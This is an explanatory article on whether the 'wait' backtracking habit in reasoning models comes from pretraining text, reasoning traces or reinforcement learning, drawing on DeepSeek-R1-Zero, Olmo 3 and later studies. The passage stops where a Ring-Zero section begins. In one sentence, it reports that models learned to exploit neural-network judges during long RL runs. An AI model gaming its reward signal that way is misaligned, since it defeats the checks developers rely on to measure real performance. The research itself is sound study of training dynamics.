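# Where the "But Wait" Pattern in Reasoning Models Comes From: Pretraining Data, Reasoning Traces or Reinforcement Learning

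## What is the "but wait" pattern, and how is it measured?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. A trace can run to thousands of words. In the "but wait" pattern, which appears in the traces of many reasoning models, the model writes "wait", "hmm" or "actually" partway through and goes back over something it has just written. Researchers disagree about whether the pattern comes from the ordinary text that every language model trains on, from worked solutions that developers add later, or from reinforcement learning that rewards right answers.

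An invented example shows the pattern at its tidiest. A model has to price 24 boxes at 17 dollars each:

> 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 148, so the boxes cost 388 dollars. Wait, 24 × 7 is 168, not 148. So the total is 240 + 168 = 408 dollars.

The word here is "Wait", which is a marker, meaning a word or phrase that announces reconsideration ("hold on" is another). The act is returning to 24 × 7 and replacing 148 with 168. Abandoning or revising an earlier step is backtracking, with or without a marker, and backtracking that corrects the model's own mistake is self-correction. The benefit is a final answer of 408 dollars instead of 388. Because the word, the act and the benefit appear so close together, it is easy to count one and believe you have counted the others.

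In real traces, "wait" can appear without a correction following it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) studies the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one example, the model answers a primary-school question about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. It reaches the correct answer, 3, within a few lines. It then writes "Wait", "hold on" and "Alternatively", reconsiders the question after each, and still answers 3. The paper calls this going over old ground "rumination", after the way a cow chews its cud.

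Backtracking can also do harm. In another of their traces, the model has to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table when three of them insist on sitting together. It reached the correct answer of 720 early on, then tried a different approach and got 240. It went back and forth between the methods and, on its twentieth cycle of reconsideration, arrived at 480.

Backtracking without a word like "wait" is harder to find in ordinary model output, so Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, suppressed such words. While a model was writing, they pushed the probability of "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and fourteen other words close to zero. On one competition problem, the model Qwen3-32B still rejected a root that did not fit its equations and checked the remaining solution against both of them. They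 selected this single example, so it shows that a model can backtrack without these words, but not how often it does. A model can also reach the right answer with neither the words nor the backtracking, for example by multiplying correctly the first time.

The distinction matters because the rechecking habit and the word "wait" may have different origins. A model could learn to recheck sums from one kind of text and to write "wait" from another.

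### The stages of training

Four stages of training could have produced the pattern. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful for studying them because its developers published the data for every stage. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes what each stage included.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 5.9 trillion tokens: 76% web pages, nearly 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, and small amounts of mathematical web pages, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. People wrote most of this for other people to read, but chatbots probably wrote some of it. The web crawl runs to the end of 2024, by which time chatbot text had been appearing on web pages for two years.

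Mid-training keeps the same next-token objective but changes the text. The mixture is much smaller (100 billion tokens for Olmo 3), and the developers choose it with particular skills in mind. Language models wrote or rewrote a large part of it. The nine sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as "thinking" data total about 8.3 billion tokens, or 8% of the mixture, across more than three million documents. These documents are reasoning traces, and the models that generated them include the reasoning model QwQ, Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. For one of the sources, the developers listed seven skills they wanted the traces to exercise, including backtracking. Their example of backtracking is working from an answer back to the original problem, which is not quite the same as the "but wait" pattern.

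A base model is one that has finished pretraining and any mid-training. It can continue a text, but it has not yet been trained specifically to answer questions at length. Its training data may already include a great many reasoning traces.

The next stage is fine-tuning on traces, in which the model learns to reproduce full worked solutions to problems. Usually a stronger model wrote the solutions, and this is called distillation. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers gathered prompts from open collections and had models generate the traces. According to Marjanović and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's first round of fine-tuning included traces that an earlier DeepSeek model had generated and human annotators had corrected, and a later round used about 600,000 reasoning examples from an intermediate version of R1.

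The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model trains only on text it writes itself. It writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem.

### Why researchers look at zero-RL

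Most finished reasoning models have been through several of these stages, sometimes more than once. DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning. When such a model writes "wait", we cannot tell from its traces alone which stage is responsible. Marjanović and colleagues warn that R1's human-sounding patterns may come in large part from how its developers selected and edited the data.

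Zero-RL applies RLVR directly to a base model, with no fine-tuning on traces in between. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek's researchers skipped fine-tuning because they hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model explores. The reward gave equal weight to getting a correct result and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. The prompt asked for reasoning first and then an answer, with no hint about how to reason. If "wait" becomes common in a run like this, the model didn't pick it up from fine-tuning traces.

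The "zero" in zero-RL means only that the model skips fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The base model may still have trained on reasoning traces. Olmo 3's zero-RL version, for example, starts from the base model whose mid-training data included 8% reasoning traces. If that version writes "wait" more often after reinforcement learning, the training could be amplifying a pattern the base model already had. Testing whether reinforcement learning can produce the pattern by itself requires zero-RL on a base model that doesn't already write "wait".

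### Three ways of measuring it

The simplest method is to count words. DeepSeek's researchers counted ten words in their own run, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "however". Raw totals tend to rise with the length of the trace, so *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which traces "wait" through the training histories of open models, uses a marker rate instead, the number of occurrences per 1,000 generated tokens. It searches the finished text for every spelling because different models split "Wait," and "wait" into tokens differently.

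A marker rate needs no judgement and anyone can reproduce it, but it ignores meaning. A count of "wait" misses a model that says "let me redo that" and includes every mention of people waiting for a bus. This is a real problem at the early stages of training. Human annotators judged only 2 of 27 uses of "wait" by Olmo 3 to be reflective after pretraining, and 15 of 27 after mid-training. Kou and colleagues had decided beforehand to call the mid-training uses reflective only if the share reached 75%, so they report only the counts.

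Because people are slow to read traces, researchers usually have another language model do it. Marjanović and colleagues gave GPT-4o written rules and human-labelled examples, had it divide 400 traces into stages of reasoning, and then checked the results by hand. This method can in principle catch backtracking that has no marker. But the labelling model may make more mistakes on traces from early versions of the model being studied than on traces from later ones, which would create a false trend.

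Kou and colleagues encountered this problem. They took 60 sentences, some from the Olmo 3 base model and some from late in its zero-RL run, and measured how often a sentence revises something earlier. Ten annotators with PhD-level training agreed on a label for each sentence through discussion, without knowing which model it came from. Two language models judged the same sentences, with any opening "wait" or similar word removed so that it could not influence their judgments. The percentages are weighted by how common each type of sentence is.

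| Who labelled the sentences | Revising, base model | Revising, late in zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human consensus | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second judge (gpt-oss-20b) | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The first judge's labels show reinforcement learning halving the rate of revision, while the human labels show a roughly twelvefold rise. Many researchers would accept this judge's overall agreement with the humans, which was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it labeled many sentences in the base model's text as revisions where the humans labeled almost none. The second judge, with an agreement of 0.71, did find a rise, so the first judge's error doesn't prove that no model can do the job. The size of the rise is very uncertain because the sample has only 60 sentences, and the 95% interval around the human figure of 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. Even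 so, a trend deserves little confidence if it rests on a single judge whose labels haven't been checked against human ones.

The third method plants an error and watches what happens. Kou and colleagues take the opening steps of a correct solution and make a copy with one arithmetic mistake in it. The model continues both versions, and they record whether a marker turns up within the next two sentences. A marker after the mistake is a hit, and a marker after the clean version is a false alarm. From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F they compute two quantities borrowed from signal detection theory:

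d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the marker separates mistakes from correct steps. The criterion, c, measures the model's overall bias against writing a marker. Suppose markers follow 69% of the planted mistakes and 31% of the clean versions. Then d′ is about 1 and c is 0. If the figures rise to 84% and 50%, d′ is still about 1 but c falls to −0.5, which means the model writes "wait" more readily but is no better at distinguishing mistakes from correct steps. A word count would show only that "wait" had become more common. Both d′ and c changed in Olmo 3's zero-RL run.

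This test needs no judge, and it ties the marker to a known error. However, it covers only the kind of mistake the experimenters insert, and a planted arithmetic slip may be easier or harder for a model to catch than its own wrong idea. The test also still relies on wording, so a model that fixes the sum without comment counts as a miss, while one that writes "wait" and then continues with the wrong number counts as a hit.

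### The design of the Kou study

Kou and colleagues' study is the widest survey of the word "wait" so far. It covers 120 endpoints (released or final models), plus intermediate training checkpoints where developers had published them. Most of the text it analyzes consists of model solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, with two to eight solutions sampled per problem. A base model counts as a "marker-free base" if it writes "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, or less than once in 20,000. A zero-RL run counts as having introduced the word only if its base model is below that threshold, its final model is at or above it, and the difference is too large to be explained by sampling noise.

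They compare rates only within a series, meaning successive versions of one model under identical prompts and sampling settings, because the rate can change a lot with the settings. Temperature, for example, controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The final Olmo 3 zero-RL model wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at temperature 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. If two papers report different rates for different models at different settings, the difference may come from the settings.

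They also excluded some runs. A released model counts only if it reaches at least half the accuracy its makers published and fewer than 20% of its responses hit the length limit. They added this rule after some models had performed far below their published scores, but before re-running any of them. Before the main run, the team registered six predictions about how the word would change during training. Three failed, one test was inconclusive and two tests were never run. Timing also matters for the main claim, because the test of where the word comes from was not among the six. They devised it after the first runs without the marker had come in, as they disclose.

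The bigger limitation is that most of the evidence on origins is observational. Models with different histories differ in both their data and their training recipe, so comparing them can date the arrival of "wait" to a stage of training but can't identify the documents responsible. Kou and colleagues trained some models themselves to get around this, but only small ones. Each published series is also a single training run, and the error bars don't show how much results would vary if the training were repeated. All the reinforcement learning runs use mathematics in English, on models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest systems. Finally, because the study tracks a word, a model that had learned to check every line of its work silently would be counted as having no marker.

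## What does each possible origin predict?

Researchers have four explanations for the "but wait" pattern, and each predicts something that can be counted before, during or after reinforcement learning.

One possible origin is ordinary pretraining text. People often correct themselves in forum posts, interview transcripts and comments under worked solutions. A model trained on such text might write "wait" when asked to think aloud, and later training would only elicit a habit it already had.

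Another possible origin is the reasoning traces used in mid-training or fine-tuning. On this account, the model learns to reproduce "wait" from those traces, whether or not the word is useful.

Reinforcement learning may instead create the pattern. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that R1-Zero developed reflection and rechecking on its own once the developers supplied the right incentives. On this view, the base model contributed language and mathematics but not the habit of rechecking.

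In the remaining explanation, training data gives the model several ways of tackling a problem, some common and some rare, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to right answers more common. A rising count of "wait" during reinforcement learning fits both this explanation and the previous one, so the table lists the base model's own marker rate first.

| Test | Pretraining text supplies it | Reasoning traces supply it | Reinforcement learning creates it | Data supplies it, reinforcement learning selects it |
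|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker rate of the base model | Well above zero before developers add any traces | Near zero until traces go in, then a jump | Near zero | Above zero wherever the data contained the pattern |
| Zero-RL from a marker-free base | Such bases should hardly exist | Word stays absent | Word appears and spreads as accuracy rises | Word stays absent, or spreads after a long delay |
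| Fine-tuning on traces | Little change | Rate jumps towards that of the traces | Rate jumps if the model that wrote the traces got the word from reinforcement learning | Rate jumps, and later reinforcement learning moves it up or down |
| Form of the word across model families | Similar everywhere, because web text is similar | Follows the wording of each family's traces | Varies from run to run, with no link to the data | Comes from the data, in changed proportions |
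| Removing the word | No clear prediction | No harm if the word is only a copied style | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls if the word itself earned the reward |

Fine-tuning on traces doesn't cleanly separate these explanations, because another model wrote the traces. If that model learned to write "wait" through reinforcement learning, and other models then copied it from the traces, both explanations would be right, but for different models.

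Suppressing "wait" to see whether accuracy drops is a weak test of where the habit came from. If accuracy does drop, researchers learn something about what the word does now but little about how the model acquired it, because a model can copy a habit that helps, and reinforcement learning can favour one that does nothing.

The best remaining test is zero-RL from a base model without the marker, because only the creation hypothesis predicts that the word will appear quickly. Kou and colleagues found that it almost never does. How strongly this result counts against the hypothesis depends on whether the model ever sampled the word during training, and on how fast a rare word can become common once sampled. We can estimate both from how the algorithm works.

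### How GRPO assigns credit

In GRPO, the current model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and the algorithm compares the solutions within that group. R1-Zero was trained with 16 solutions per problem and 32 problems per step, for a total of 512 solutions per step. Each solution could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200, and up to 65,536 after that.

Leave aside the reward for formatting and say that a solution's reward, r, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, A, by comparing it with the rest of the group:

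A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Finally, the update makes the text of solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, including any "wait". To limit the change, clipping removes the incentive to move a probability beyond a set ratio in one update, and a KL penalty discourages drift from a reference model. The KL penalty was weak for R1-Zero because its coefficient was 0.001 and the developers replaced the reference model every 400 steps with the latest version of the model in training.

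Now suppose that 5 of the 16 solutions contain "wait" once each, and that 3 of those 5 are right. The total push on the word is 3 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +4.0, so training makes the word more likely. The total would be the same even if, in all three right solutions, the model had made no mistake before writing "wait" and had only repeated a correct calculation before carrying on.

More generally, the push is positive whenever solutions containing the word are right more often than the group as a whole (here 60% against 25%), even if the word didn't help produce the right answers. All 16 solutions address the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't produce that correlation, but carefulness could if the model's more methodical solutions tend to include both a "wait" and a right answer. The push can also be negative for reasons unrelated to the word's usefulness. Rechecking makes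 solutions longer, and a solution that hits the length limit before giving an answer gets no reward.

According to Kou and colleagues, the reward strengthens the link between the marker and the useful move after it, rather than the link between an error and the marker. They therefore expected "wait" to spread to places where nothing had gone wrong. They also describe two rival accounts, and all three predict the same rising word count. In the "honest report" account, the model gets better at noticing its mistakes and uses "wait" to report them. Sensitivity (the d′ of the planted-error test) should then rise along with frequency, and inserting the word after a correct step should change little. In the "ritual" account, noisy credit has reinforced a word that does nothing, much as B. F. Skinner's pigeons in the 1940s repeated whatever they had happened to be doing when food arrived. Inserting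 or deleting the word should then have no effect, and larger groups should produce fewer rituals because their advantages are less noisy.

### Could training encounter a word that the base model almost never writes?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model writes, but a word missing from a test sample of the base model's output could still spread during training. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, however small, and a test sample can only set an upper limit on that probability.

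Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, one of the base models in the Kou survey, wrote "wait" zero times in 424,454 sampled tokens. By the rule of three, an event that never occurs in n trials probably has a true rate below 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. The model's true rate of "wait" is therefore probably below about 0.007 per 1,000 tokens, or one in every 141,000.

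At that rate, a group of 16 solutions of 5,000 tokens each, or 80,000 tokens in total, would contain the word about 0.57 times on average. The chance that the word appears at least once is 1 − e^(−0.57), or about 43%. If each solution is only 500 tokens long, the group has 8,000 tokens and the chance falls to about 5%.

But a training step covers many groups. With 32 groups per step, as in R1-Zero's training, even 500-token solutions would produce nearly two occurrences per step at the ceiling rate. If the true rate were a hundred times lower, 1,000 such steps would still produce about 18. These figures treat each occurrence as independent, but a model that has written "wait" once is more likely to write it again in the same solution, so the occurrences would fall in fewer solutions than the calculation implies. The model may also write "wait" more or less often on the training prompts than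 on the test prompts.

So a word that was missing from the test sample may well appear during training. If it then fails to spread, one explanation is that solutions containing it earned no more reward than the others. That would count against the creation hypothesis more heavily than if the model had never produced the word. The other explanation is that the word did help but was too rare at the start to spread before training ended.

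### How fast can a rare habit grow?

At each decision point, a simplified model either writes "wait", with probability p, or carries on. Let Δ be the average reward for writing "wait" minus the average reward for carrying on, so that Δ = 0.1 means that writing "wait" raises the chance of a right answer by ten percentage points. The model keeps a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do when choosing a token.

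Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the slope that training follows in a case like this. The push on an option's score is its probability multiplied by the gap between its own reward and the average reward. For "wait" the gap is (1 − p)Δ, so its score rises at the rate ηp(1 − p)Δ, where η is the learning rate. The other option's score falls at the same rate. The difference between the scores therefore grows at 2ηp(1 − p)Δ. Under softmax, p changes by p(1 − p) times the change in that difference, which gives

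dp/dt = 2ηp²(1 − p)²Δ

The p² matters most when the word is rare, and it has two sources. A rare word seldom appears, so it seldom collects any reward. And when its score does go up, softmax turns the increase into a change in probability that is itself proportional to p. For a small starting probability p₀, the time needed to become common is about

1 / (2ηΔp₀)

During RL, a word that starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes roughly a hundred times as long to become common as one that starts at 1 in 100. If we treat every token as a decision point, "wait" would become common nearly 700 times faster in a base model that writes it five times per 1,000 tokens than in one at the ceiling of 0.007 times per 1,000. Two zero-RL runs with the same algorithm and the same reward for rechecking could therefore look very different because their base models were trained on different text.

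The equation also predicts that a gradual increase can look sudden on a graph. If p starts at 1 in 10,000, it stays below 1 in 100 for about 99% of the time it takes to reach one half, then rises quickly. A sudden rise in "wait" late in training, like the one *DeepSeek-R1* describes, could therefore be the visible end of a slow climb that began with the base model, so it doesn't by itself show that the model has discovered something.

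A third option makes it even harder for a rare one to become common. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, in which the model starts by choosing the worst option 94% of the time. If the best option starts at 5% and the runner-up at 1%, the model gets close to the best option within about 100 updates. If the best option starts at 1% and the runner-up at 5%, the model drifts towards the runner-up instead. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026), which revisits the example, reports that the model then takes more than 7,000 updates to escape. Something similar could happen with "wait". If a base model already checks its work silently, or opens its checks with "however", and this works nearly as well, the existing habit will collect most of the reward first. "Wait" could then stay rare even if it would have worked slightly better.

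Real training differs from this idealisation in at least three ways. First, a neural network's decisions share parameters instead of each having a separate score. An update that makes "wait" more likely in an algebra problem may therefore make it more likely in geometry too, and an update that favours rechecking in general may also make the word more likely. This sharing could make the word's frequency grow faster or slower.

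Sampling noise also matters, because the equation uses the exact average reward, whereas real training estimates a word's effect only from the solutions that contain it. If "wait" raises the model's success rate on the earlier problem from 25% to 35%, each occurrence gets an average advantage of about +0.23, but individual advantages are still +1.73 or −0.58. It would take about 90 occurrences for the average to be two standard errors above zero. A word that appears 18 times in a run could easily become less likely by chance.

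The third omission is clipping, which limits how much each update can raise a word's probability. If the algorithm applied it token by token and allowed a 20% increase per update, a word would need about 36 updates at that limit to climb from 0.007 to 5 per 1,000. This would slow the rise, but a run of several hundred steps is long enough to fit those updates. DeepSeek's developers used a far looser setting for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, allowing roughly an elevenfold increase, and they warn that low settings cut off the learning signal for many tokens.

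### What changes if the data already contains good examples?

If the base model has some useful habits already, reinforcement learning can improve accuracy just by changing how often the model uses each of them. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, build this into a formula. They assume that each reasoning pattern has a fixed success rate and that training changes only how often the model picks it. The best achievable mix, given a KL penalty with coefficient β, is then

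new share = old share × exp(success rate / β) / Z

where Z makes the shares add up to one. A pattern with an old share of exactly zero keeps a share of zero. Anything above zero is another matter. With β at 0.001, a single percentage point of extra success multiplies a pattern's share, relative to its rivals, by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. So even a very rare pattern wins in the end if it works slightly better, and its problem is the time it takes to get there. Chen and colleagues prove that training goes quickly when the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best one. When the runner-up still beats the overall accuracy, their guaranteed finishing time grows extremely steeply as the best pattern gets rarer. It is an upper limit, though, and doesn't prove that training has to take that long.

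Their experiments on number puzzles, long sums and competition mathematics give some support to the assumption of fixed success rates. Reinforcement learning changed the mix of patterns considerably but often left each pattern's success rate roughly unchanged. For two of the three tasks, another language model sorted the solutions into patterns, and they acknowledge that the sorting needs further checking.

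Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) give a cleaner demonstration in *Select and Improve*. They controlled which strategies a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had available for an artificial kind of arithmetic in which shuffled labels replace the numbers. Working forwards suits problems where the model must find the result of a series of operations, and working backwards suits problems where it is given the result and must find the starting number. They fine-tuned one version on forward solutions only, one on backward solutions only, and one on a mixture. All three reached about 80% on short problems. After GRPO on longer problems, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%, while the mixed version passed 95% in every run. The mixed version had learned which strategy to use for which problem, but neither of the others developed the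 strategy it lacked.

They then changed the training problems so that 75% or 90% of them suited working forwards, and the share of forward solutions rose to match. The model was only fitting its method to the problems, but a count of forward solutions would have made it look as if reinforcement learning was amplifying a reasoning style. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking may grow in other models because it, too, suits the training problems, though they didn't test this. Their KL penalty was also fifty times stronger than R1-Zero's and their runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, so I wouldn't read the missing strategies as proof that reinforcement learning can never produce a new one.

 

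*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly selection can work when good examples are rare but present. The main task is parity, which means multiplying together a string of +1s and −1s. A fraction p of the training examples are long and show the running product after each number. The rest are short and give only the answer. A model can easily learn to produce the long solutions, but computing the answer in one step is so hard to learn that its short solutions are right only half the time. After next-token training, the model imitates the mixture, writing a correct long solution with probability p and a short guess otherwise, so its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2.

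The simplest form of reinforcement learning they analyse keeps only the correct solutions and trains on those. All the long ones survive and half the short ones do, so the new share of long solutions is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

Each round doubles the odds of a long solution. Starting from 1%, the share goes to 2%, 3.9%, 7.5%, 13.9%, 24.4% and 39.3%. Until the share passes one third, a model that always picks its most probable next token stops after one number and does no better than chance, but after that it writes out the full product and gets every answer right. A starting share of 1% therefore needs six rounds to pass the threshold, and a share of one in a million would need only 19. The number of rounds grows with log((1 − p)/p), where p is the starting share.

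Each round takes many updates, so that result is less optimistic than it looks next to the 1/p₀ of the two-option model. In each round the model trains until it matches the new mixture, and this can take more updates as p shrinks. Long solutions also have an unusually large advantage here, since they are always right and guesses are right half the time. If a habit raised the success rate only from 50% to 55%, each round would multiply its odds by 1.1, and going from 1 in 10,000 to even odds would take about 97 rounds.

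The pattern also appears in experiments. When the strings had 50 numbers and 25% of the examples were long, accuracy stayed near chance after more than ten million sequences of next-token training alone, while adding GRPO raised it to 100% within a few dozen updates. Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school problems, only 5% of which included the working. GRPO quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained with the working on every problem, and its answers grew longer as it improved. Late in training, its solutions stopped resembling the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect this reflects material from pretraining.

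This theory supports the division of labour between data and reinforcement learning in producing "wait", because it assumes that correct, detailed examples are already in the data. If p = 0, the formula keeps the share at zero. The theory does not yet cover backtracking specifically, because the long examples in the parity task contain no mistakes, whereas a useful "wait" usually comes right after a wrong step. Tsilivis and colleagues leave the effect of such flawed working to future research.

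## Why was reinforcement learning first credited?

The case for reinforcement learning began with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its developers gave it no reasoning traces to imitate and rewarded only right answers and correct formatting, yet "wait" went from nearly absent to common during training. Nobody had told the model to recheck its work, so reinforcement learning looked like the source of the pattern.

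The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The run lasted 10,400 steps and sampled about 5.3 million solutions. A program compared each maths answer with a reference answer, and a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. The researchers avoided using a neural network as a judge because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long runs. This helps the case for reinforcement learning, since no such judge could have rewarded "wait" just for sounding careful.

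The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. Solutions also grew much longer, although the model was not rewarded for length. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this "self-evolution". Kou and colleagues trace the popular story of an "aha moment" to this run, and note that other teams then counted similar words in their own runs and reported that reflection had emerged.

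### The "aha moment"

The phrase comes from a trace in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero tries to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After a gap in the printed text, it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and squares both sides again. The excerpt ends soon afterwards.

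This is good evidence that the model used the word and went back to an earlier step, but poor evidence that it corrected itself. The printed algebra before "Wait" is correct, and the second attempt opens with the same step as the first. The part the researchers cut may contain a mistake, but the printed trace contains no error, correction or final answer. It could equally be the start of the kind of rumination that Marjanović and colleagues found in R1.

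The wording can't have come from the reward, which contains no words. "Aha moment" is an English idiom that the base model must have picked up from its training text. This doesn't show where the habit of going back over earlier steps came from.

### Problems with the word counts

The researchers also counted words that suggest reflection. Three experts each listed such words, and they merged their lists into ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the training run. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

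These are counts, and the solutions were getting longer. If an early solution has 600 tokens and uses the ten words 3 times in total, and a late one has 6,000 tokens and uses them 18 times, the count rises sixfold but the rate falls from 5 to 3 per 1,000 tokens. The researchers describe R1-Zero as generating "hundreds to thousands of tokens" to work through a problem, so growth on this scale is plausible. The five- to sevenfold rise may therefore mean only that the model was writing more. Two of the ten words, "but" and "however", are also common in explanations that involve no reconsideration.

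The spike in "wait" is also hard to interpret because it came close to step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the length limit. They report that this change made both accuracy and response length jump. We can't tell whether the spike came before or after the change, because "after step 8,000" is only a rough figure.

In a later experiment, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 104-billion-parameter model with response limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Responses under the higher limit were nearly twice as long, but the reward was only marginally better. Raising the limit may have affected R1-Zero less, because the *Ring-Zero* algorithm favoured long responses by design. A higher limit also makes rechecking more likely to be rewarded, because fewer solutions are cut off before they reach an answer.

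Still, the new limit can't explain where "wait" came from, because the word was already appearing occasionally thousands of steps earlier. If the marker rate had stayed the same, doubling the length would at most have doubled the count, and "spike" suggests a bigger increase. So the rate probably rose, but we don't know by how much or in how many solutions, since a single "Wait, wait. Wait." adds three to the count.

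The count also depends on language, because all ten words are English and R1-Zero sometimes mixed Chinese and English within one solution. The count would miss a check that the model announced in Chinese, and a shift towards English during training would look like a rise in reflection. The researchers suggest that the mixing, which the reward didn't target either, came from the pretraining data, since DeepSeek-V3-Base had trained mostly on Chinese and English text.

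The accuracy figures also weaken the link between "wait" and the improvement. On the three easiest levels of the MATH problem set, R1-Zero quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. If "wait" was nearly absent early in training, the model must have learned to solve most of those problems without it. The word could still have mattered for the hardest level, where accuracy climbed from about 55% to 90%.

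The most important missing number is the marker rate of DeepSeek-V3-Base. "Nearly absent" early in the run implies that the rate was low, because the model had barely changed by then. But it could still have been above 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, the threshold Kou and colleagues use to call a base model marker-free. If early solutions averaged 500 tokens, a model exactly at that threshold would write "wait" about 13 times in each step's 512 solutions, which could easily look like zero on a graph scaled to fit the later spikes. Other researchers have since tested DeepSeek-V3-Base for reflection directly.

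### The training data of DeepSeek-V3-Base

According to an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add text generated by language models, even in the last phase of pretraining. However, they found that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that the base model may have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly.

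In the same passage, they write that the base model had seen a significant volume of "reasoning trace data" because its training data included so much mathematics and code. They say this let it produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and improve the good ones. This is close to the explanation that data supplies the pattern and reinforcement learning selects it. In the main text, however, they describe the model as developing its strategies "autonomously".

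I would put more weight on the appendix because it describes a mechanism, but it doesn't show where "wait" came from. "Reasoning trace data" could mean textbook solutions that go from question to answer without any mistakes. A model could learn algebra from such solutions without ever seeing a correction. The researchers don't report how many of the pages or OpenAI answers contained corrections.

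The dates are also evidence against the suspicion that R1-Zero was simply copying another reasoning model. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has a knowledge cut-off of July 2024. OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024, and published examples of its long traces at the same time. Unless the stated cut-off is wrong, the base model couldn't have learned "wait" from those examples. It could still have learned it from older sources, such as people correcting themselves on forums or earlier chatbots apologising for a mistake and trying again.

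To test this objection, DeepSeek's researchers applied about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 one, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. So reinforcement learning can raise accuracy a lot without o1's traces. The researchers conclude that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies by itself, but they report only accuracy for this run. Without a count of "wait" or any measure of backtracking, we can't tell whether the model learned to recheck its work or just made fewer mistakes the first time.

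The late rise of "wait" in R1-Zero doesn't decide the matter either, because the two-option model from the previous section also produces a late, sudden rise. While the word is still rare, its probability after t steps is roughly

p₀ / (1 − t/T)

where p₀ is the starting probability and T is the step at which the word takes off. Suppose T is 8,200. The probability then only doubles by step 4,000. It reaches about seven times its starting value by step 7,000 and about 41 times by step 8,000. That is a fair match for "nearly absent", "occasional" and "spiked". But I chose T to fit the story, and a real run has noise and a changing length limit, so the match only shows that selection is a live possibility. To go further, we would need to know p₀ and whether anything in the training data had put it there.

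### Ring-Zero, a trillion-parameter run

DeepSeek's researchers had first tried reinforcement learning on smaller base models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. As the responses got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves. The researchers concluded that the method needs a sufficiently capable base model, which raises the possibility that self-checking emerges more clearly at a larger scale.

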